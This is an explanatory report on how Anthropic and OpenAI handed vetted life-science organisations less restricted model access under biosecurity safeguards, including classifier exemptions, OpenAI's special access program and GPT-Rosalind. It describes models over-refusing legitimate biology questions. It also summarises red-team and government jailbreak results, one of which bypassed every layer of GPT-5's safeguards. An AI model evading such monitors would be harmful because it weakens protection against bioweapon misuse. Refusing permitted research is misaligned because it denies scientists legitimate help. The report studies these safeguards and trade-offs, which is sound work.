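Anthropic did not mention ASL-3, the classifiers or exemptions when it described Claude for Life Sciences. It did not offer buyers a less restricted model or warn them that the classifiers might block some of their questions. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk or any other customer could still have had an exemption, because a company could have bought the product and separately passed Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic published nothing about whether any of them had one.

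Anthropic described a separate route to fewer restrictions, through vetting, on a help page for blocked users. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, it told scientists who needed access for legitimate work that it had "access control systems for vetted users" and asked them to contact its support team. Anthropic did not name Claude for Life Sciences as a way to get that access, and it never presented a purchase as a substitute for vetting.

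The rest of the help page suited life-science customers poorly. Anthropic advised users to leave out biological or chemical information that their application didn't need, but a biology laboratory can hardly follow that advice. The filters could also react to encoded data such as git commit hashes, which identify versions of code. A bioinformatician might include these in an ordinary request, and Anthropic suggested adding text to explain them.

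Connectors could make false positives more common, though Anthropic published no figures on this. For example, if Claude retrieves a notebook entry about modifying a virus, the filters might block a scientist's harmlessly worded request.

A blocked user could continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, but would lose the improvement that Anthropic advertised. On Protocol QA, the user would drop from a model that scored 0.83 to one that scored 0.74, which is below the human baseline. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.02% on harmless prompts doesn't show how often users would be blocked, because it was also measured without the classifiers.

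Later terms make it clearer that the product itself was not a form of special access. In January 2026, Anthropic opened its new life-science connectors and skills to all Claude subscribers, including individuals on the Pro plan. Anthropic could not have manually vetted every subscriber the way it said it vetted exempted organizations.

### Research credits for academics

Universities and nonprofit groups had another route to Claude that could look like special access. In May 2025, Anthropic announced free credits for scientists through its *AI for Science program*, with a particular focus on biology. The credits pay for use of Claude through its API, which lets a laboratory's own software send requests to the model.

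Applicants had to belong to a research institution. Anthropic judged projects on their scientific merit, their potential impact and whether Claude could really help with them. It considered applications on the first Monday of each month and offered successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits for six months. The $20,000 limit was in place from the start, according to *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice for its researchers.

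Anthropic also screened each project for biosecurity, to make sure the research could not enable harmful uses. BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research* listed this screening among the selection criteria when the program launched. A researcher who passed had therefore told Anthropic her institution, her team and the nature of her work, which is much of what it would need to judge an exemption. She received credits but no exemption. Anthropic reserved its nonpublic models for a small number of partners who tested them before release.

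That separation had a practical reason. Anthropic described the program as free and high-volume, and told unsuccessful applicants not to expect individual replies. A team processing applications in monthly batches probably could not also check each laboratory's computer security and monitor its use of an unrestricted model. This was still frustrating for a virologist, because Anthropic could approve her project as safe and then block the questions she needed to ask.

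In July 2026, Anthropic invited applications for grants of up to $50,000 in credits for research on rare genetic diseases, and said that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions" (Anthropic, 2026). This time, early-stage biotech companies could apply too. Anthropic didn't explain how it would decide on exemptions, or whether a new start-up would need the established relationship that it had required of exempted organizations in 2025. The research it had in mind was also fairly safe. For example, Every Cure, which already had a grant, used Claude to look for new uses for existing drugs.

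The general program grew as well. In August, Anthropic raised the maximum to $50,000 per project and began looking for more applicants outside biology. It also opened a team plan for scientists that month, with an initial 10,000 seats. Standard use was free, and premium was $15 a month. The August rules excluded residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and still required a biosecurity assessment for every application. By October, the program had partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026).

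### From connectors to drug programs

The commercial product expanded first into work that raises few biosecurity concerns. Anthropic had concentrated on early research in October 2025, and in January 2026 it added tools for clinical trials and regulatory submissions. Claude could now search the US register of clinical trials and, for customers of the trial-software company Medidata, use past enrollment data to help choose trial sites. With a new skill, it could also draft trial protocols that took account of the relevant US Food and Drug Administration rules. Anthropic also added research sources, including ChEMBL, a database of drugs and other biologically active compounds.

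In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Science, an application that brings databases, code and computing power together for researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) calls it the company's most significant expansion in the life sciences. One agent, a version of Claude that works through a task in several steps, coordinates the research and can pass parts of it to specialist agents. Another checks citations and calculations. Each result comes with a record of how Claude produced it, including the data and code, so a colleague can try to reproduce it.

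Anthropic made larger claims for Claude as the product expanded. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Zubair Jandali, who led the company's healthcare and life-science sales, told the launch audience that Claude could now "run the work" instead of only helping with it. In January, Kauderer-Abrams had warned customers against letting Claude write clinical trials and deal with regulators without human involvement. Jandali's claim is easier to accept for computer analysis than for laboratory work. By his own account, the experiment still happens at the bench, and an application that organizes data and code cannot carry it out alone.

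Claude Science ran on Anthropic's existing models, which had gone through the company's standard biosecurity evaluations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026). It did not come with a less restricted model. At the same event, Anthropic said it would start its own drug programs at the preclinical stage, before tests in people. It chose neglected diseases, which Kauderer-Abrams said drug companies don't usually find attractive. That choice reduces the risk that Anthropic will compete directly with its customers, at least for now.

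By September, Anthropic also had a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed this in an interview in NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, although a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. People familiar with the project described an effort to have Claude direct laboratory robots with limited human intervention. If it succeeded, novices' lack of practical skill would be less of a barrier, though they would still face others and would need access to such robots. Anthropic's spokesperson said human oversight remained essential for safety.

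The difference between buying a life-science product and getting special access became more important. In October 2025, customers received Anthropic's most capable model, with filters that blocked some biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries. A drug company that wanted Anthropic's strongest models for that work had to be admitted to the Life Sciences Verification Program, even if it had already bought a life-science product.

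## OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program

OpenAI announced special access in June 2025, a month before it first applied its High safeguards to a model. Over the summer it named the program, set its terms and created a way to apply, but it did not report admitting anyone. Anthropic, by contrast, put its classifier exemptions into use but said little about them.

### From a promise to a named program

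On 18 June, OpenAI wrote that it was developing "policy and content-level protocols" to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models." The announcement was two sentences near the end of a long post about restrictions. OpenAI didn't explain the protocols, but they presumably had to cover who could use such a model and what information they could get from it. It had in mind partnerships to develop diagnostics, new testing methods and countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other defences against a biological threat).

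OpenAI described the plan three more times.

| Document | Stage of the program | What users would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blog post, 18 June 2025 | Protocols in development | "Maximally helpful models" |
| ChatGPT agent system card, 17 July 2025 | OpenAI "building" an unnamed trusted access program | A less restricted version of ChatGPT agent |
| GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | Still "building," now under the program's full name | Less restricted versions of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini |
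| Help-center article, undated | Still "building," but customers may request an application | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

OpenAI probably wrote the help-center article between mid-July and early August, because the article refers to the "recent" June post and the ChatGPT agent card but not to the GPT-5 card.

OpenAI promised less over time. Its earlier phrase, "maximally helpful," suggests a model that answers whatever a scientist asks. From July onwards, OpenAI described the model only as "less restricted," and some requests stayed blocked for everyone. OpenAI clearly did not mean to give outside laboratories the "helpful-only" versions it makes to measure what its models can do without refusals. In the July card, it treated the theft of such a version as a danger that its security controls had to prevent.

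The intended users also changed. In June they were institutions, in the two system cards they were "vetted and trusted customers," and in the help-center article they were institutions that already had a contract with OpenAI.

### Who could apply

Most of what OpenAI disclosed about the terms is in its article *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The program is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI." An institution asks its OpenAI account representative for an application. OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators," of which it names three: the applicant's biosafety, security controls and intended use.

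Biosafety means the equipment, training and procedures that keep dangerous organisms from infecting laboratory staff or escaping. Anthropic's published conditions for an exemption did not include it. Checking it is sensible because a laboratory with good intentions and poor procedures could still cause an outbreak. OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology covers help that could lead to a biological threat accidentally or deliberately. Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI did not ask for a long relationship or a clean record as a customer, so a new customer could in principle qualify.

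OpenAI left much of the review undefined. It did not say which biosafety standard an applicant had to meet, whether anyone would visit the laboratory, or whether it would check individual scientists as well as their employer. It gave no price or time limit for a decision, and it described no appeal process. The word "select" also lets OpenAI reject an institution that meets every condition.

A drug company with a company-wide ChatGPT contract starts by having its research director email the account representative. The director describes the project, such as work on an influenza vaccine, and provides evidence about the laboratory and its computer systems.

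A professor who runs a small virology group and pays for ChatGPT by credit card has no account representative to email, so she can't get OpenAI to consider her laboratory's biosafety record, however good it may be. If her university has a contract, she may be able to apply through the university, but OpenAI would then presumably want to know about the university's security as well as hers. A start-up that uses OpenAI's models inside another company's software has a similar problem, because the software company holds the contract. So does a public-health laboratory or nonprofit that has never bought anything from OpenAI.

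OpenAI acknowledged in the article that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers who are pursuing beneficial applications." How much friction researchers face depends on their subject, but whether they can avoid it depends on their employer's contract, which has little to do with what they study.

A reasonable argument for requiring a contract is that it identifies a legal entity OpenAI can hold responsible if something goes wrong. For example, the terms attached to OpenAI's later application form require customers, other than some government bodies, to cover the cost of third-party claims if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the rules. A small laboratory might not be able to make that promise credibly. But OpenAI could have got most of the same protection from a separate research agreement with a university or nonprofit, an option the help-center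 article doesn't include.

### What approval unlocked

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that, for an approved customer, the model "will provide detailed responses to dual-use prompts, while still blocking weaponization generations." For example, if a vaccine scientist's virus stopped growing in culture, the public model would explain the likely causes in general terms. Under special access, the model could review her protocol and suggest specific changes.

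The help-center article's wording is slightly more cautious than the system cards'. According to the article, approved customers get "more detailed" answers, and OpenAI still blocks content associated with "weaponization or other acute risks." OpenAI doesn't define the other acute risks, so it could withhold more than the system cards suggest. Its usage policies still apply, and it continues to monitor approved customers for abuse.

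The program probably required more engineering than Anthropic's exemptions, which applied only to the classifiers. OpenAI restricted dual-use answers through both the model's training and the monitor, so the model would still withhold those answers if only the monitor changed. To provide the access it promised, OpenAI would also need to train or instruct the model differently. Its description of "a less restricted version of gpt-5-thinking" fits that reading, but OpenAI did not explain how it would make one.

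The monitor's task would also be harder for approved customers, because it would have to distinguish weaponization content from high-risk dual-use content rather than just separate both from the rest of biology, as it does for the public. OpenAI's published accuracy figures cover only the public task, so they don't show how often the monitor would wrongly block an approved virologist or let a weaponization answer through to someone misusing her account.

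The line between weaponization and dual-use work is also hard to draw from OpenAI's written categories. Its examples of weaponization are helping someone evade DNA-order screening and helping to optimize an attack, while its dual-use category includes stabilizing a self-replicating agent and even the agent's "operational deployment." A vaccine developer who has to keep a live vaccine virus stable in storage may ask nearly the same technical questions as an attacker with a related problem, so the monitor would often have to infer the purpose from context.

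Some legitimate researchers would get little from the program even if OpenAI approved them. Companies that make DNA to order check the sequences for dangerous genes, and people improving those checks need to know how someone might evade them. OpenAI supported stronger screening in its June post, but it classifies help with evading screening as weaponization. That default is defensible, because a leaked method could weaken a safeguard that many countries rely on, but it excludes people with an obvious claim to be doing biodefense.

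OpenAI's tests of later 2025 models give a rough idea of what a laboratory would gain. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 protocols they had used and added three questions to each about a run that had gone wrong. Among the 12 experts who took the test, the 80th percentile score was 36.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports a score of 40% for that model, counting refusals as correct. However, on open-ended questions about errors in published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. A laboratory could expect a useful second opinion on a failed experiment, but not a replacement for an experienced colleague.

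The TroubleshootingBench protocols came from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and the models declined to answer some of the questions. A scientist who has a contract and needs to troubleshoot a failed experiment could reasonably want a version that answers such questions.

### The risk that OpenAI called minimal

In the July card, OpenAI listed several risks that would remain after all its protections were in place, including one it called "Controllability via Trusted Access." It reasoned that once some customers have a less restricted version, the safety of the whole system depends partly on how well the program works, including on "the safety and security controls of program participants." A laboratory with careless password practices, for example, could undermine OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI considered this risk minimal because the access conditions were strict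 and its vetting would cover biosafety and security.

The August card repeats the passage almost word for word, including a reference to "the agent system," although the card is about GPT-5. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have reconsidered the question for a model it was also selling through its API. In both cards, the program was only planned, so "minimal" was a prediction about vetting that had no public record.

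The prediction is most convincing for novices, who are the main concern in OpenAI's threat model. A novice is unlikely to have a contract with OpenAI, a laboratory with good biosafety and a plausible research project.

The threat model also covers experts who get direct help in creating, modifying or deploying a known threat. The program gives detailed answers to the kind of institution where such experts work. As with Anthropic's exemptions, vetting an institution may not reveal a malicious employee, and an attacker could take over an approved account. OpenAI listed account takeover among the methods it expected attackers to try.

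The red-team results in the August card are less reassuring for special access than for the public model. OpenAI hired 19 testers with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5's API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks after ten days and about 380 hours of work. OpenAI thought three contained specific information that would be useful in practice for developing a weapon, but said the monitor would have blocked all three. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58. It attributed the other two to errors in its grading.

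The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found several jailbreaks that bypassed GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged most of the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing it. OpenAI thought anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

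In all three exercises, the monitor caught most of what the model's training had missed, but it is also one of the safeguards that special access has to loosen. Many of these attacks sought help with a weapon, so a monitor set for approved customers might still have stopped them. However, OpenAI published no test of that setting, and some of the 58 answers could have been dual-use content that the program would deliberately allow. FAR.AI, a research organization that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI in July, had already warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring was a potential single point of failure.

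OpenAI judged the risk low that a user could put together dangerous knowledge from many answers that look harmless individually, because novices had gained little from ChatGPT agent in its quiz study. This reassurance doesn't carry over to special access either, because those novices were using a product with safeguards designed for the public. Nobody published an equivalent study with the less restricted version.

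Limits on data retention could weaken the program further. A reviewer might need weeks of a customer's questions to recognize a weapons project, but some API customers have agreements that stop OpenAI from keeping the model's answers. Drug companies have good commercial reasons to want such an agreement. OpenAI did not say whether an approved customer could have one, or what records it would keep instead.

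Some points also support OpenAI's view. The company described the program as limited, and a few known institutions are easier to monitor than millions of anonymous users. Weaponization requests stay blocked, and trained virologists would presumably gain less from the model than novices. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior staff, also used an internal report on the safeguards to reach its decision. That report contains details that OpenAI withheld from the public, and may include a fuller analysis of the vetting.

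But OpenAI had set itself a very demanding standard for detecting harmful use. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that neither 99% accuracy nor an error rate of one in 100,000 would be enough. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he told Axios, as quoted in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He was talking about automated systems and the people who back them up. A vetting process that switches off part of those systems ought to meet a similar standard, but OpenAI published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether it did.

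Describing the risk as "minimal" was probably accurate in the summer of 2025, because a program with few or no participants creates little risk. Whether it would still be accurate with fifty participants depended on details that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Was the program running in 2025?

OpenAI released several more models under its High biology safeguards that year. It did not mention the program in its September *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5-Codex, or in its November *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the December *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and the biology section for GPT-5.2-Codex don't mention it either.

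The later cards may not mention the program because they are mostly updates, and in each OpenAI said that it was applying the safeguards it had already described for GPT-5. The original GPT-5 card includes the special access program in its section on safeguard design, so a reader could assume that the program carried over too. But the updates leave it unclear whether an approved customer could have had a less restricted GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. A laboratory that depended on special access would have wanted to know, each time OpenAI released a new model, whether it would lose its access or have to stay on an older one.

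OpenAI was more willing to discuss its work with defenders in cybersecurity than in biology. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that technical restrictions might not be enough because defensive and offensive work often look alike, so it was also trying to help defenders. For example, it was using a security research agent called Aardvark to improve open-source software. The same argument applies to vaccine research, but OpenAI did not make it for biology in the card.

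Meanwhile, OpenAI's models were refusing more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in OpenAI's set of long questions about making biological threats. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's thinking model scored lower than its predecessors on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge because it refused more often. With refusals counted as passes, it scored 83.33%, above the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI wrote both tests around the steps of creating a biological threat, so it may have wanted these refusals. But they suggest that the case for a special access program was growing stronger during the months when OpenAI said least about it.

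OpenAI did not name a participant, give a number of participants or applicants, or announce a start date in any of its 2025 descriptions of the program. The help-center article is ambiguous about whether the program had started. It opens with "We are building," but then says that the program "is" for select institutions and that customers "may request an application." OpenAI may have been collecting applications for a program it had not finished, or it may have quietly admitted a few customers and never revised the opening sentence.

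Copies of the article from 2026 don't settle the matter. A June copy still opened with "We are building" and was marked as updated 13 days earlier. A July copy had the same opening and was marked as updated 20 days earlier. So OpenAI had edited the page, or at least saved it again, about a year after the first announcement without changing that sentence. By then it had a newer offer for biologists, a specialized life-science model called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI introduced the model in April 2026 and made it available worldwide to eligible organizations that September through what it called its trusted-access program, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The older page may simply have been out of date.

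The lack of named participants is not strong evidence that the program wasn't running, since Anthropic named none of its exempted organizations either. A biodefense laboratory may not want to disclose that it has a model with fewer restrictions, since that would make it a target. But Anthropic stated that its exemptions existed, while OpenAI described its program only as something it was building or planned to introduce. OpenAI had an application route by the end of 2025, but no one could confirm from the public record that the program was running.

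### Companies that worked with OpenAI

OpenAI did name several life-science companies it worked with in 2025. It did not present any of the three best-known collaborations as special access.

OpenAI gave Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had funded, access to GPT-4b micro, a model that the public could not use. It was a small version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained further on biological data, including protein sequences. The two companies used it to redesign some of the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. Retro's scientists then tested the redesigned proteins in human cells.

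OpenAI reported the results in August 2025. More than 30% of the model's versions of one factor, SOX2, switched on stem-cell markers better than the natural protein did, while OpenAI put the usual success rate in such screens below 10%. The best redesigned proteins raised the markers more than 50-fold over the natural ones. A marker is a sign that a cell is changing, so a 50-fold rise does not mean 50 times as many usable stem cells, and it is still far from a treatment. The two companies that produced the results also shared an interest in their success.

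GPT-4b micro was a specialized research model, not a less restricted version of a mainline one, so Retro's use of it was not special access in OpenAI's sense. The collaboration also began before OpenAI applied its High safeguards to any model. But the collaboration shows that OpenAI was willing to give a partner it had chosen without a public application process biological capabilities that it withheld from everyone else.

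The agreement with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large supplier of laboratory equipment and services, was closer to Anthropic's enterprise deals. In October 2025 the companies announced that Thermo Fisher would use OpenAI's models in its business, including the division that runs clinical trials for drug companies, and would give employees ChatGPT. They published no experiment with the announcement. Speeding up trial paperwork and customer service doesn't require detailed answers about growing viruses, and the companies did not say that Thermo Fisher would get such answers.

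Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up in which OpenAI had invested, used a mainline model, GPT-5, in practical laboratory work to improve a cloning protocol, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy the result. GPT-5 proposed changes, and people carried them out in the laboratory and gave the results back to the model for another round. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that the best combination of changes was 79 times as efficient as the original protocol. Most of the gain came from changing the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, and a smaller part from adding two proteins that help the pieces join.

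A 79-fold gain in one step doesn't make a whole research project 79 times as fast, and its importance depends on how good the starting protocol was. OpenAI had deliberately chosen a harmless experimental system, but the work was similar to the Gibson assembly task that the public model had refused in SecureBio's tests. The safeguards may have allowed Red Queen Bio's requests because the details were different, or OpenAI may have relaxed the safeguards for the study. OpenAI did not describe Red Queen Bio as a participant in the special access program, so the experiment isn't evidence that the program was running.

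### Government researchers and the biodefense summit

Government laboratories were the other likely candidates for special access. In its June post, OpenAI said it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI might be used in laboratory experiments. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the company wanted to do more with the US national laboratories. He mentioned using the technology against people who might try to misuse it, a broader aim than vaccine research.

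The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got early versions of the models. The British institute also saw OpenAI's content policy and the reasoning of its monitors, neither of which was public. In four rounds of testing before the release of ChatGPT agent, the institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and OpenAI patched all seven. This unusually deep access was meant to find faults in the safeguards and did not give either body a less restricted model for its own biological research.

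OpenAI planned to bring some of these groups together at a biodefense summit in July 2025. It said it would invite "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" to discuss dual-use risks, share progress and consider how its models could speed up research. It wanted to work more closely with the US and allied governments and to better understand how advanced AI could help with work ranging from countermeasures to new therapies. It named no guests in the announcement and did not say any would receive special access.

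The summit was for government researchers and nonprofits, but the help-center article limits the program to institutions with an OpenAI service agreement. A public-health scientist could have explained at the summit what her laboratory needed from a less restricted model and then, if her institution had no such agreement, have had no account representative to ask for one.

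## GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's application route of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI gave scientists without a contract a way to apply for special access. The main route was GPT-Rosalind, a series of life-science models that only approved organizations can use, and a separate application form covered OpenAI's mainline models. In 2025 OpenAI had promised vetted customers a less restricted version of a model that the public also used, but the first GPT-Rosalind models were specialized models that it never released to the public.

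### From a US preview to worldwide sale

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a research preview for qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. The company built the model on its newest internal models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Customers could use it in ChatGPT, through the API, and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other multi-step work. The Decoder reported that use during the preview would not count against customers' existing credits.

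To qualify, an organization had to do legitimate research "with clear public benefit," have controls to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. The public-benefit condition was new. OpenAI did not define public benefit in the launch post, but the first customers included drug companies, which suggests that commercial drug development qualifies.

OpenAI restricted access only to the model. On the same day, it released a free Codex plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and anyone could use the plugin with a mainline model.

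OpenAI next extended access to government laboratories and nonprofits. On 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Through this program, OpenAI pays for developers of defensive tools, such as outbreak models and early-warning systems, to use GPT-Rosalind. Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world can apply. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefense missions. It had planned to invite largely the same groups to its 2025 summit, when its special access program was only for institutions with a service agreement.

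One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops screening for DNA orders. It screens sequences by what they would do, so that it can catch dangerous designs that don't resemble any known gene. In 2025 OpenAI had classified help with evading such screening as weaponization, and it did not say in the announcement whether it would make an exception for Fourth Eon.

In June OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and opened the series to eligible organizations outside the United States. According to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, it also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account. The preview ended on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October.

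OpenAI announced a separate offer for university laboratories, the Rosalind Academic Plan, on 15 October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. An approved laboratory can have up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats free for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The seats include GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's standard models. The plan is for laboratories at US universities, and the principal investigator or a designated lead applies.

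A professor who runs a small virology group in Ohio and pays for ChatGPT by credit card could therefore apply in October 2026, but not a year earlier. If her university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she has to go through the university. A professor in Toronto can't use the academic plan and would need an institutional agreement or a place in the biodefense program.

### What OpenAI changed in the model

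OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5, its mainline model at the time, on additional life-science data. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, published on 3 June 2026, states that the model "is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and that the primary safeguard is trusted access, under which OpenAI chooses who can use the model. With its public models, OpenAI instead withholds dual-use details from everyone.

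OpenAI compared the two models on ten tests. It designed the first four in the table to measure usefulness to scientists, and the other six to measure abilities that could also help someone misuse biology.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedChemBench | Work out how to turn molecules into useful drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genomic and similar data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
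| LifeSciBench | Complete research tasks supplied by working scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| LabWorkBench | Link changes in a laboratory protocol to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Find serious errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer obscure questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | 81.1% | 78.3% |
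| Virology troubleshooting | Pick the causes and fixes of failed virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Protein binding | Pick the one protein of five that attaches to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| DNA design | Design DNA that binds certain proteins better than a free tool's designs do | 13.6% | 13.8% |

The extra training helped most with practical laboratory work. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained nine points and scored well above the 80th percentile of human experts. A scientist with a failed experiment would probably notice that difference, but would be less likely to notice the gain of about one point in genomics. The model also used 31% fewer tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) in genomics, which can make a long analysis faster and cheaper.

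Some of the improvement could come from the change in refusals. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the troubleshooting questions, its score would understate its ability, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would gain points just by answering them. OpenAI did not report how often either model refused or how it scored refusals, so the results don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from this change.

OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting. In the card's tables, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The ProtocolQA gap of 0.9 points is about one of the test's 108 questions, and OpenAI may have treated both results as ties.

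OpenAI had not specifically trained the model on virology or on creating biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, scored even higher on virology, at 55.3%. The public model had at least as much knowledge of the subject, so the main attraction of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for a vaccine researcher was that it refused fewer questions.

The two design tests suggest that the model was still poor at some advanced tasks. In the protein test, it received five very similar candidates that established software had already rated as likely to bind. It had a computer, a web browser and four attempts, but was not told how many of the candidates actually worked. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50% in this test and, in DNA design, beating the free tool 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell far short of both. OpenAI rated it High capability in biology, the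 same level as GPT-5.5 and below Critical, the top level of its framework.

### Vetting in place of a real-time block

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 runs without the real-time monitor that blocks dangerous answers from OpenAI's public models. The model was still trained to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also vets customers before approval, monitors for abuse afterwards, and includes security requirements in the contract.

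This arrangement is looser than the one OpenAI described in 2025, when it said it would keep blocking weaponization answers for approved customers. If someone tricks GPT-Rosalind-5.5 into helping with a weapon, no monitor blocks the answer before it reaches the user. For GPT-5, OpenAI had relied on the monitor to block the dangerous answers that testers' jailbreaks produced. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card contains no jailbreak tests and no figures for how reliably the model refuses malicious requests.

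There is still a good argument for dropping the block. The 2025 monitor made many mistakes on hard cases, and scientists who work on dangerous viruses routinely ask about such cases. A vaccine company would gain little from weeks of vetting if a classifier then kept cutting off useful answers.

OpenAI also knows what approved customers said they would use the model for, which it doesn't know about ordinary customers, and it monitors for use that doesn't match. Suppose a company gets approval to design cancer antibodies, and one of its accounts starts asking how to grow influenza virus at high concentrations. A reviewer who has the company's application can see the change and ask the company about it.

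OpenAI uses automated classifiers, signs of unusual account activity and information from the customer to find such cases. Specialists review high-risk activity "where available," but OpenAI did not say how quickly. OpenAI can ask the customer for an explanation, or narrow or revoke its access.

The 2025 terms included nothing about individual scientists. Customers for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 must limit access to people with a legitimate need, give each person no more access than the work requires, and remove it when the need ends. They also need controls against insider risk (misuse by their own staff). This is an improvement, but it leaves the checks on individuals to the customer. A large drug company probably has a security department that already does this, but a start-up with 12 employees probably doesn't.

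OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, judging that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That judgment may well have been right for a preview with selected customers, but it is harder to be confident about a product on sale worldwide, because OpenAI has still not published results showing how well its vetting works.

### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the return to a mainline model

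OpenAI's next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, was much closer to the promise of 2025. Released on 30 October, it has the same weights as OpenAI's mainline model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. OpenAI added no biology data and did no further tuning. It changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. The difference presumably comes from the instructions OpenAI gives the model or the software around it.

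OpenAI compared the two models on its biorisk knowledge test. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. OpenAI scored each model's most common answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly, against 63.3% for Astra. The models have the same weights and should have the same knowledge, so nearly all of that 15-point gap must come from Astra's higher refusal rate. This is the clearest published measure of what special access gives a scientist, although it covers only one multiple-choice test, about biological threats rather than everyday research.

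The older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused even less, at 1.8%. Its special training may have removed most of its refusals, while GPT-Rosalind-6 may have inherited Astra's tendency to refuse, which OpenAI only partly overrode. The newer model could therefore decline a laboratory's question that the older one answered. Customers with the right approval can keep using the older model, which would solve that problem for now.

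OpenAI also reported large gains over GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on tests of useful work. Scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from working scientists. These scores are comparable only with each other. In June OpenAI had reported 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on its test of scientists' tasks, higher than the new model's score in October. OpenAI presumably changed the questions, the scoring or the settings in between. It also ran the October tests with the largest reasoning budget it had tried, and used a different setup for the genomics test from the one customers get.

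Because OpenAI did no extra biology training, these gains must come from GPT-6 Astra itself. A chemist who asks the public model about an ordinary cancer drug should get about as good an answer as GPT-Rosalind-6 would give, as long as the safeguards don't block the question. GPT-Rosalind-6 would have an advantage mainly in subjects such as virology, where the public model is most restricted.

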